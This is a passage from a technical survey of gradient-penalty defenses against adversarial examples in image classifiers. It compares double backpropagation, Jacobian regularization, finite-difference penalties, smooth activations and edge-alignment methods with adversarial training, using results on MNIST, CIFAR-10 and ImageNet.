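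3. The penalty λ‖g‖² joins the loss.
4. A second backward pass goes through all the recorded operations and yields the derivative of the total with respect to the weights.

The derivative of ‖g‖² with respect to the weights is 2(∂g/∂θ)ᵀg. The matrix ∂g/∂θ has an entry for every pair of an input value and a weight, so it is far too large to store. The second backward pass computes (∂g/∂θ)ᵀg without forming the matrix.

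For example, suppose a model with a single weight w has output wx and loss ½(wx − y)², with w = 3, x = 1 and y = 2. The loss is 0.5 and the input gradient, w(wx − y), is 3. Ordinary training uses only the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight, x(wx − y), which is 1. The squared input gradient is 9, and its derivative with respect to the weight is 2 · 3 · (2wx − y) = 24. With λ = 0.05, the total derivative is 1 + 0.05 · 24 = 2.2, so the penalty more than doubles the size of the step that reduces w.

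The second derivative of a ReLU is zero wherever it exists, so in a ReLU network the second backward pass accounts for how the weights change the slope within the image's linear region but not for how they move the region's borders. Training can therefore reduce the slope at the image while a much steeper region moves closer to it. Smooth activations have a nonzero second derivative, and a later ImageNet experiment with them had much better results.

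### Tests with transferred attacks

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) ran what seems to have been the first thorough test of double backpropagation as a defense. They used a small network, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They compared the penalty with no defense, with defensive distillation, and with FGSM training, which used a budget of 0.3 and weighted clean and attacked images equally.

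Most of their evidence comes from transferred attacks, in which the attacker uses FGSM to make an adversarial example on one network and tries it on another. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better for perturbations up to 0.3, the size used in training. Above that, the gradient penalty generally did better. This is the reverse of the usual claim that gradient penalties work only for small perturbations, since 0.3 is large, about 76/255.

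But a single-step attack computed on a different network is weak. FGSM was much more effective when it used the regularized network's own gradients, and Ross and Doshi-Velez write that their regularized models "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", meaning attacks with full access to the network. Adversarial examples made on these models also fooled all the other networks about equally well. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the most robust network, but it still failed on examples made on a gradient-regularized network.

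Two other attacks try to make the network predict a chosen wrong class. The targeted gradient sign method steps toward that class, once or repeatedly, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack changes a few influential pixels at a time. Ross and Doshi-Velez did not report accuracy for the repeated version or the saliency map attack, because the altered digits often looked like the target class. Instead, they showed a sample to 11 people. Of the MNIST images that fooled the regularized network, people identified 16.4% as the target digit, compared with 2.0% of those that fooled the undefended network. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%.

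These results suggest that an attacker has to change more of what a person sees to fool a network trained with the penalty. But the study was a small pilot and left out the adversarially trained network, so it can't show whether the penalty is better than adversarial training in this respect.

The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while FGSM training roughly tripled it, but networks trained with the penalty seemed to need more batches to reach high accuracy. FGSM training requires the least compute of any kind of adversarial training, so even a small saving over it would be useful. However, there are no results from this experiment for accuracy under PGD, the attack that later comparisons rely on.

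### The loss gradient and the full Jacobian

Double backpropagation penalizes the gradient of a single number, the loss. A network with K classes also has K logits, each with its own gradient with respect to the pixels. Together these gradients form the rows of the Jacobian matrix J. For the cross-entropy loss, the chain rule relates the two:

g = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇zₖ

Here zₖ is the logit for class k, pₖ is the probability the network assigns to that class, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is confident and correct, every factor pₖ − yₖ is close to zero, so the loss gradient is tiny even if the logits change steeply with the pixels.

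Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalize the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries:

‖J‖² = Σₖ ‖∇zₖ‖²

This norm doesn't shrink as the network grows more confident. Multiplying the weights of the earlier linear classifier by 10 reduces its loss gradient to 2 × 10⁻⁸ but raises its logit gradient from 1 to 10. A Jacobian penalty would therefore discourage the change that a loss-gradient penalty rewards.

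The Jacobian also gives a first-order estimate of robustness. The distance from an image to the boundary between two classes is approximately the difference between their logits divided by the norm of the difference between their gradients. That norm is at most √2 times the norm of J, so, to first order, the smallest fooling perturbation has an L2 norm of at least

(lead of the correct logit over its nearest rival) / (√2 ‖J‖)

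Shrinking all the logits would reduce J without improving this ratio, but the cross-entropy term discourages this because it is lower when the lead is large. Like the other first-order estimates, this one assumes that the gradients are constant up to the boundary.

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained their networks normally before adding the penalty in further training, which gave better clean accuracy on MNIST than using it from the start. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that treats the nearby decision boundaries as flat, steps toward the nearest one, and repeats until the prediction changes. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation needed to fool the undefended network was 1.21% of the image's L2 norm. This rose to 1.43% with a penalty on the loss gradient and 3.42% with the Jacobian penalty, which did not reduce clean accuracy. Combining the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training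 raised it to 6.03%.

Adversarial training alone gave only 1.23%, which reflects a weak baseline more than a strong Jacobian penalty. Finlay and Oberman later found that PGD training at 8/255 increased the average fooling distance on CIFAR-10 about sixfold, from 0.12 to 0.74 in the L2 norm. The earlier comparison used a much less effective form of adversarial training and included no PGD attack. The Jacobian penalty probably improves on the loss-gradient penalty in that earlier setup, but the experiment doesn't show that it can replace adversarial training.

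Computing J exactly takes one gradient per class, or 1,000 per image on ImageNet. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) describes an estimate of ‖J‖² that needs less computation. The method draws a random unit vector v with one entry for each of the K classes and computes the gradient of v · z. The squared norm of this gradient, multiplied by K, equals ‖J‖² on average. On MNIST, one random vector per training step gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation.

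Later work changed which parts of the Jacobian the penalty affects. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compares the full penalty with one applied only to the correct class's row. *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory* (2023) replaced random vectors with deliberately chosen ones, which improved accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 2.5% on CIFAR-10.

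### Equal trade-offs at 1.3/255

In CIFAR-10 experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, gradient penalties and seven-step PGD training had nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at about 1.3/255. This is the best evidence that a gradient penalty can equal adversarial training. The researchers used one six-layer convolutional design and varied only the training method and its strength, so they could compare whole trade-off curves. Most other papers compare a few networks whose clean accuracies differ.

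The curves for each penalty and the matching single-step adversarial training also nearly coincided at equal strengths, as the first-order theory predicts. The cross-Lipschitz penalty, which penalizes differences between the gradients of the logits, gave a poorer trade-off than the other methods at high strengths, although Jakubovitz and Giryes had found it more effective than a loss-gradient penalty against DeepFool on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The ranking of these methods probably depends on their strengths and on the attack, so a comparison at a single setting is weak evidence that one method is better in general.

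In their experiment with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained a network with PGD at each size and tested it with an attack of only 0.2/255, or 0.08% of the pixel range. Clean accuracy was the same at every size. Stronger PGD training slowed the growth of the gradient with image size, and it barely reduced accuracy until that growth had nearly stopped.

Enlarging an image adds no information, so they repeated the experiment with about 80,000 real ImageNet pictures in 12 broad classes. Vulnerability still grew with image size, but PGD training now reached a better trade-off on the full-sized pictures than on shrunken copies, so the benefit of the extra detail outweighed the added vulnerability.

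The same experiments showed a problem with measuring or penalizing gradients only on training images. During training, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap was wider for larger images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks return to the large gradients they had at random initialization. They had trained these networks with PGD, so adversarial training has this problem too, and a gradient penalty would not obviously fix it.

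Growing confidence probably contributes, since it increases the gradient on misclassified images, which are more common in the test set. The test results fit this explanation. After about 40 epochs (passes through the training data), the cross-entropy on test images began to rise although the error rate was still falling. Vulnerability rose with the cross-entropy, so stopping training early produced networks that were more robust but less accurate.

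### Replacing the second derivative with a finite difference

Double backpropagation becomes expensive for large networks. Finlay and Oberman therefore estimate the gradient norm from two values of the loss, which requires no second derivatives. Their training step has five parts:

1. A forward and a backward pass compute the input gradient g at the image x.
2. Dividing g by its L2 norm gives a direction d of length 1. For defense against L-infinity attacks, d is instead the sign of g divided by √N, where N is the number of input values.
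3. The software detaches d, which means that it treats d as a constant from then on and doesn't differentiate through the calculation that produced it.
4. The network computes the loss at x and at x + hd, a short distance h away.
5. An ordinary backward pass computes the derivative of the loss plus λ times the penalty below, and the optimizer updates the weights.

penalty = [ (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h ]²

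As h shrinks, the quotient in brackets approaches g · d, which is the L2 norm of the gradient for the first choice of d and the L1 norm divided by √N for the second. Finlay and Oberman found this finite-difference method about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks of the size used for MNIST and about 50% faster on their CIFAR-10 networks.

Because h isn't zero, the quotient also depends on curvature. In the one-weight model above, the gradient is 3 and d is +1. With h = 0.1, the loss rises from 0.5 at x = 1 to 0.845 at x = 1.1, so the quotient is 3.45. The extra 0.45 comes from the second derivative of the loss with respect to x, which is w² = 9, multiplied by h/2. For an image, the same expansion gives

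(ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h ≈ g · d + (h/2) dᵀHd

where H is the Hessian. The penalty squares the sum of both terms, so training can reduce it by flattening the slope or by straightening an upward bend. Exact double backpropagation would penalize only the 3.

The penalty affects curvature only along the direction d and only over the distance h, which was 0.01 in the experiments. A full 8/255 perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is 174 times as long in the L2 norm. A curvature of 100 along d adds 0.5 to the quotient, while a curvature of 1 adds only 0.005, even though it could still matter at the edge of the budget. A downward bend reduces the quotient, so it can partly hide a steep slope.

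The loss nevertheless became much flatter over longer distances. On CIFAR-10, the strongest L2 penalty reduced ω(1.0) from 3.13 in the ordinary network to 0.05, and the largest gradient norm in the sample from 122 to 1.3. Finlay and Oberman's tables include no network trained with exact double backpropagation, so it is unclear how much of the flattening came from the finite step and how much from the smaller gradient.

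### Results by perturbation budget

Finlay and Oberman compared their penalty with seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNeXt-34 convolutional network. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other attacks, one of them gradient-free, and counted an image as robust only if all four failed. This was a strong test for 2019, and stronger than PGD alone, since another attack found a closer adversarial example than PGD did on a significant share of the images. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified under L-infinity attacks.

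| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 | 2.06 |
| PGD-7 at 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 | 10.82 |
| PGD-7 at 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 | 12.10 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45 | 24.92 | 70.41 | 5.22 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 | 5.15 |

At 2/255, the network trained with the stronger penalty was 1.7 percentage points behind the one adversarially trained for that budget, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 images. At 8/255, it was 12.7 points behind the network adversarially trained for 8/255. The paper reports that adversarial training was ahead by only about 5% at both budgets. That roughly matches the gap at 8/255 to the network trained for 2/255, but greatly understates the gap to the network trained for 8/255.

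Clean accuracy makes the result at the small budget less impressive. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 beat the stronger penalty on clean images and at both budgets. The weaker penalty had almost the same clean error as that network, 6.45% against 6.17%, but its error at 2/255 was eight points higher. The penalty compares better with PGD training at 8/255, which had a clean error of 16.33% and a higher error at 2/255 than the penalty. Users who care mainly about small perturbations might prefer the penalty to PGD training at 8/255, but adversarial training at 2/255 would serve them better than either.

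Training with the penalty took less than half as long as training either adversarial network. Finlay and Oberman didn't include three-step PGD, which needs 8 passes per batch instead of the 16 that seven-step PGD needs. It would probably have taken about six hours, not much longer than the penalty. Their results therefore show time saved over one common form of adversarial training, but the time saved over faster forms could be small.

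Under L2 attacks, the average distance needed to fool the network with the strongest penalty was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the network adversarially trained at 8/255. This test favored the penalty, which used the L2 norm, while the other network was trained against L-infinity attacks. The penalized network also had the higher clean error, at 20.31%.

Finlay and Oberman also tested this L2 network with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. A large enough majority proves that no perturbation within a certain L2 distance can change the vote. At a distance of 0.5, 63% of the images could not be certified as correctly classified, compared with 92% for an ordinary network. Two methods designed for smoothing left 57% and 43% uncertified. The proof applies to the vote, not to the network on its own, but gradient masking can't explain the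 improvement because certification doesn't depend on any attack.

On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, with the L2 penalty. They reported top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct class isn't among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Training | Clean top-5 error | At 2/255 | At 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.94 | 90.21 | 98.94 | 20.30 |
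| L2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 7.66 | 70.56 | 97.53 | 32.60 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 1 | 10.26 | 52.79 | 95.93 | 33.87 |

The stronger penalty gave real protection at 2/255 but almost none at 8/255. Training with it on four consumer graphics cards took 67% longer than ordinary training, a little more than the 50% mentioned in the paper's introduction. Finlay and Oberman didn't train an adversarial network for comparison because it would have taken too long. The experiment therefore shows that a gradient penalty is practical on ImageNet, but not how it compares with adversarial training.

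### A penalty without input gradients

All the methods so far differentiate with respect to the pixels at least once per training step. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, replace that derivative with information from the forward pass. A ReLU layer outputs its input vector z plus a correction that cancels the negative entries. For any given z, the correction equals −vvᵀz for some unit vector v, which is closely related to the Householder reflection that flips a vector across a plane.

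For each ReLU layer, the method passes this correction through all the later layers with their ReLUs removed. The resulting vector φ has one entry per class and measures how much that layer's nonlinearity contributes to the logits. Training multiplies φ by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the result to the actual logits, and penalizes the network if its original prediction becomes less likely. In the examples Johnson and Rim show, training with this penalty made φ about a hundred times smaller.

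The same expansion yields a few directions in pixel space to which the network should be especially sensitive. Johnson and Rim found seven for their MNIST network, whose input space has 784 dimensions. At one perturbation budget, AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on 28.0% of the images. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay along the seven directions cut the success rate to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions cut it only to 25.4%. The directions clearly matter to the attack, but moving images along them directly succeeded only 7.8% of the time, even with perturbations up to three times as large.

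Unlike the usual budgets, theirs limits the L2 norm of the perturbation to a fraction of the image's own L2 norm, so an image with more bright pixels gets a larger allowance. A typical MNIST image has a norm of about 9.2, so a relative budget of 0.02 equals an L2 budget of about 0.18. Spread evenly over the image, that would change each pixel by 1.7/255. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for networks trained with the penalty or with PGD, all at a relative budget of 0.075.

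| Relative L2 budget | Undefended | Householder penalty | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.050 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.100 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The penalty matched PGD-40 up to a budget of 0.012 and PGD-3 up to 0.02. At those budgets, the undefended network classified more than 98.6% of the images correctly, so no defense could improve accuracy much. Once the attacks did serious damage, both forms of adversarial training were much more accurate than the penalty. The gap was larger under L-infinity attacks, which none of the networks had been trained against. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 70.1% with the penalty and 86.5% with PGD-3.

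An epoch took 12.7 seconds with the penalty, 110.5 with PGD-40 and, by Johnson and Rim's formula, 13.4 with PGD-3. PGD-3 thus took almost as little time per epoch as the penalty, and was equally accurate at small budgets and more accurate at large ones. The penalty's time also excludes the extra time needed to train from 25 random starting points and keep the best network. Johnson and Rim attribute the decline at larger budgets to the expansion, which describes the network only near the clean image and becomes inaccurate once a perturbation switches many ReLUs on or off.

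## Gradient penalties in networks with smooth activations

Gradient penalties tested up to 2019 came close to adversarial training only at small perturbation budgets, and Finlay and Oberman's gave almost no protection at 8/255 on ImageNet. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came within five percentage points of adversarial training at the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255. They used ordinary double backpropagation on a network with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU.

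A smooth activation resembles ReLU but bends gradually near zero. The two in these experiments, SiLU and GELU, multiply their input z by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 as z grows. For SiLU, also called Swish, the factor is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For GELU, the usual choice in transformers, it is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below z. Far from zero, both functions are almost identical to ReLU.

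### The objective and the training recipe

The training loss for an image x is

λ₁ ℓ(x) + λ₂ (ε/σ) ‖g‖₁

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, g is its input gradient and ε is 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 appears because the software divides pixel values by roughly that number before they enter the network, so a change of ε in the picture becomes a change of ε/σ at the network's input. The second term is therefore λ₂ times the largest first-order loss increase that a 4/255 attack can cause. Unlike the classic version of double backpropagation, it uses the norm itself and not its square.

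The weights are λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 1.2, so the penalty counts 1.5 times as much as the cross-entropy. To first order, training with these weights is the same as training only on images attacked with a budget of 6/255.

The main network was Swin-B, which splits each image into small patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. Training started from a public copy already trained to classify ordinary photographs. This shortened a full run from 300 epochs to 100, or from about three weeks to one on eight V100 GPUs.

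Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained one copy with the penalty and another with PGD-3. Both runs used a recipe other researchers had developed for adversarial training, with the AdamW optimizer, heavy random alteration of the training images, and averaging of the weights over time. For the penalty run, they halved the learning rate and raised λ₂ gradually over the first five epochs.

### Accuracy at each budget

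The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD-3 at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap in robust accuracy between the gradient penalty and adversarial training grows from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. Even 1/255 is a serious test, since it reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. At 4/255, the penalty reaches 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Each batch takes 63% as long as in adversarial training.

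Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that the gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 might be larger if the adversarial network had been trained for those budgets. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results support this. Under attack at 2/255, their network adversarially trained at 2/255 had an error rate six points lower than the one trained at 8/255. But the penalty was also set for 4/255, and a weaker one might do better at small budgets too. A fair comparison would retrain both networks for each budget.

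The tests at larger budgets used PGD with 100 steps at closely spaced values up to 32/255. The accuracy gap kept growing but stayed below ten points. Up to 12/255, the penalized network's accuracy was about a hundred times chance, which means roughly 10% or more on 1,000 classes. A gap below ten points is less reassuring at the largest budgets, where both accuracies approach zero and a few points can be a large share of what remains. PGD-100 is also weaker than AutoAttack. At 4/255 it left the penalized network with 54% accuracy, about two points more than AutoAttack did.

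The same method also worked on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network, reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack with the penalty and 42.05% with PGD-3 adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 77.74% with the penalty and 69.81% with adversarial training.

However, the CIFAR-10 baseline is weak. Madry and colleagues' much older but larger network was more accurate both on clean images and under AutoAttack, and later adversarially trained networks were far more accurate still. The baseline's training budget is also labeled as 4 in the results, apparently meaning 4/255, although the test budget was 8/255. The 2.45-point gap is therefore little evidence of how the penalty would compare with well-tuned adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

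### Replacing ReLU in the same network

Swin-B differs from the networks in earlier studies in many ways besides its activation. To isolate the activation's effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made copies of a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced their ReLU activations with GELU or SiLU. This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained all three versions, including the ReLU one, for three epochs. They then trained each for 50 epochs with either the penalty or PGD-3. Both weights in the objective were 0.5 for these runs.

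| Training | Activation | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| PGD-3 | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| PGD-3 | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| PGD-3 | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty and by one point with adversarial training. With either smooth activation, the gradient penalty gave robust accuracy less than three points below that of adversarial training, and slightly higher clean accuracy.

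The ReLU network's clean accuracy of 17% shows that training failed. A standard ResNet-50 trained successfully with Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty, but it gained far less robustness. The controlled test therefore shows that a ReLU network can't be trained successfully using exact double backpropagation with this penalty strength and recipe. A weaker penalty would probably have preserved clean accuracy but provided less robustness.

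### Why a corner makes the penalty hard to train

An optimizer needs information about how the penalty will change when the weights change. A single unit with input z = wx + b and activation φ contributes vφ(z) to the loss and vwφ′(z) to the input gradient. Suppose vw is 10 and a training step raises b by 0.02, which moves z from −0.01 to 0.01.

With ReLU, φ′ jumps from 0 to 1, so the contribution jumps from 0 to 10. Its derivative with respect to b is zero before and after the step, so the derivative gives no indication of the jump. With SiLU, the contribution rises only from 4.95 to 5.05. Its derivative with respect to b is about 5, which correctly predicts a change of 0.1 for a step of 0.02.

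In a large network, many units are near the corner of their activation function, and every weight update switches some of them on or off. Johnson and Rim work out the effect of a single switch in a ReLU network without bias terms. Switching a unit off subtracts the outer product of two vectors from the matrix that turns pixels into logits. One vector describes the pixel pattern that drives the unit, and the other describes the unit's effect on the logits. If both vectors are long, one switch can change the input gradient sharply. Training on attacked images is less sensitive to this, because the loss is continuous at a corner even though its slope is not.

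Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training collapsed even in smooth networks if the optimizer was non-adaptive or the learning rate was too high at the start. The gradient is very large at that stage. Its average L1 norm was 3,892 in a public Swin-B with ordinary training, compared with 37 in an adversarially trained one. The penalty therefore has to fall by a factor of about a hundred, and it dominates the loss until it does.

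Adam and its variant AdamW divide each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent derivatives, so derivatives a hundred times larger don't lead to steps a hundred times larger. The run began at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, much lower than the main rate but ten times the starting rate in the adversarial recipe. Earlier studies that used other optimizers may have failed partly because of that choice, so the activation may not explain all of the improvement over them.

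The amount of smoothing may matter too. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation bends near zero. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. This held for three training methods and two architectures.

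GELU's largest second derivative is only about 0.8 and SiLU's is 0.5, so both are smoother than ideal by this measure. An activation such as z/(1 + e⁻¹⁰ᶻ), with a maximum of 5, would fall within the best range. But Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once and did not test gradient penalties. Double backpropagation uses the activation's second derivative directly, so the best range for it could well be different.

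### Stronger penalties and clean accuracy

To see whether a stronger penalty would close the gap, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the penalized Swin-B for another 30 epochs at several settings, with λ₁ + λ₂ fixed at 2. Robust accuracy at 4/255 peaked at 52.48% with λ₂ = 1.4, still 3.64 points below adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 77.78%, slightly above that of the adversarially trained network, to about 76.2%, a point below it.

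### Checks for gradient masking

Because a small loss gradient can be a sign of masking, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues went beyond AutoAttack and ran several tests from the checklist of Carlini and colleagues on their Swin-B:

- Doubling the steps of all the AutoAttack components except the gradient-free one, from 100 to 200, raised the attacks' success rate by 0.02 points.
- Adding the two further attacks in the extended version of AutoAttack raised it by 0.08 points.
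- Accuracy under PGD leveled off as the number of steps grew and approached zero as the budget grew.
- Adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network left the penalized network with 63.59% accuracy, compared with 54% for PGD-100 on its own gradients.
- PGD that followed the raw gradient instead of its signs, within the same L-infinity budget, left 65%.

The transferred examples were much less effective than the direct attack, whereas masking would have produced the opposite result. The CIFAR-10 experiment provides further evidence against masking. Switching from PGD with 50 steps and five restarts to AutoAttack reduced the penalized network's accuracy by 7.1 points and the adversarially trained network's by 6.8, so PGD overstated the robustness of both by about the same amount. Masking could still hide a few successful attacks, but it is very unlikely to account for most of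 the 51.58%.

### What adversarial training still does better

At the clean images, the average L2 norm of the gradient is 0.31 in both robust Swin-B networks. The largest curvature averages 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million in the ordinary network. The penalty thus flattened the loss around the clean images even though it contains no curvature term.

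The differences appear farther from the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the networks along a straight line from each clean image to an adversarial example found by five-step PGD. The gradient and the curvature rose faster in the penalized network. Its loss was lower than the adversarially trained network's very close to the image and higher beyond that. The loss also departed from a straight line between random points within the budget, and the average error was more than twice as large with the penalty.

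The Taylor expansion predicts this pattern. In the penalized network, the ratio of curvature to gradient averages 2.15, so curvature can outweigh the gradient beyond an L2 distance of about 0.9. A perturbation that changes every value of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 has an L2 norm of about 6.1. At least in the most curved direction, then, the gradient at the clean image stops giving a good approximation well within the budget. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalized network overfits to the clean images, because training constrains its gradient only there.

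Applying the penalty at other points supports this only weakly. Ten more epochs with the penalty on images with random noise raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. One epoch with the penalty on PGD-3 images raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49%, but this version needs the attack that the penalty was supposed to replace.

The adversarially trained network nearly always has a large gradient on clean images that it misclassifies, while the penalized network often has a small one. The penalty applies to every image, including misclassified ones, so it partly acts to make wrong answers stable. Adversarial training also produces many near-zero derivatives in the green color channel, for unknown reasons. An attempt to imitate this by doubling the penalty on that channel slightly reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

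### Aligning gradients with image edges

In a robust network, the gradient resembles the image itself, with the largest values along edges, while in an ordinary network it looks like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured edges by summing the squares of the horizontal and vertical rates of change in brightness at each pixel. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between this edge map and the size of the gradient was about −0.45 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.56 for both robust ones.

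They then tested whether training for this alignment would make a network robust. For each image, the method picks a class at random, favoring those to which the network assigns higher probability, and computes the gradient of that class's logit. The penalty falls as the cosine similarity between this gradient and the edge map rises. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the penalty doesn't directly shrink the gradient.

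A Swin-B trained this way had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. That robust accuracy is about 62% of what adversarial training achieves and well below the norm penalty's 51.58%, even though training took 128 epochs instead of 100. This much robustness is surprising from a penalty that ignores the gradient's size. However, the gradient could still shrink as a side effect, so its direction alone may not explain the result.

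Two variants failed on a ResNet-50 with GELU. Training to align the loss gradient with the edges left the similarity at 0.00 after 27 epochs. Aligning each pixel's largest absolute derivative instead raised the similarity to 0.96, but accuracy under ten-step PGD was only 2.80%. This was because the network had learned gradients of the right size at each pixel, but with signs that flipped rapidly between neighboring pixels. The successful version, which kept the signs, reached a similarity of 0.74 and an accuracy of 25.46%, compared with 38.22% for adversarial training.

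Alignment with the image does seem to be a useful sign of robustness in networks that haven't been trained for it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, ranked 38 models, including some that combine vision and language, by comparing the edges of an image with those of its input gradient. The score used a few unlabeled images and one gradient for each, and it agreed with attack-based rankings on 84% of pairs of models, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the gradient's values among the pixels greatly reduced the agreement, so the spatial pattern carries information beyond the gradient's size. The failed variant is a reason not to train on such a score, since a network can match the edges closely and still be easy to fool.

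*Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* describes a related penalty on the gradient's high-frequency components, which change quickly from pixel to pixel. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the penalty more than doubled accuracy under PGD, though a PGD result alone can't rule out gradient masking.

### DeepDefense

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and colleagues, 2026) aligns the loss gradient with the input image by rewarding a high cosine similarity between the two. It also aligns the gradient at each of the first few layers with that layer's input. If the loss gradient points exactly along the image vector x, a small perturbation perpendicular to x doesn't change the loss to first order, so the attacker has to move along x. With pixel values between −1 and 1, as in the paper's experiments, moving along x raises or lowers the contrast, which networks usually tolerate.

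The argument for regularizing several layers is that small distortions can grow as they pass through the network. *DREG* (2026) makes a similar argument for penalizing the derivatives of individual layers, since a network can have a small input gradient even though some of its layers amplify their inputs. But an attacker can change only the pixels, so amplification that later layers cancel doesn't help the attacker, at least to first order.

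Lin and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a very small network of two convolutional and three fully connected layers. They applied DeepDefense to the first three layers and used their own version of edge alignment. They attacked only images that all the networks classified correctly, so the percentages are not comparable with those from other papers. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

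| Attack | Ordinary | PGD training | DeepDefense | Edge alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% | 62.44% |
| Adaptive PGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% | 33.79% |
| Targeted adaptive PGD | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% | 15.42% |
| Square (gradient-free) | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% | 45.13% |
| FAB | 98.03% | 97.10% | 98.51% | 97.91% |

DeepDefense beat adversarial training by 15 points under adaptive PGD and 25 under FGSM, and the paper presents it as the more robust method. But the last four attacks in the table together make up AutoAttack, so on the full test DeepDefense can score at most 19.35% and adversarial training at most 27.90%. The FAB result is uninformative because FAB left even the undefended network with 98% accuracy, although another attack fooled that network on every image.

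The drop from 57.82% to 19.35% is a clear sign of gradient masking. Both figures come from adaptive PGD, but the second attack targets specific wrong classes and uses differences between logits as its loss. The adversarially trained network dropped only 14 points under the same change. The Square attack, which uses no gradients, also succeeded against DeepDefense more often than plain PGD did.

A gap in the method's reasoning could explain this. The gradient of the squared-error training loss is a sum of the ten logit gradients, each multiplied by the error in that logit. Lin and colleagues infer that if this sum points along x, each logit gradient does too, but that doesn't follow. When a network fits an image almost perfectly, all ten errors are tiny, and small changes in them can turn the sum toward x while the individual logits remain steep in other directions. An attack on logit differences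 can still use those directions.

Lin and colleagues also report that DeepFool and another attack that searches for the smallest fooling perturbation needed perturbations 20 to 30 times larger against DeepDefense. They explain that the alignment counteracts DeepFool's search, which comes close to describing masking. These attacks give only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a search that follows misleading gradients can return a perturbation far larger than that distance.

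## Penalizing curvature

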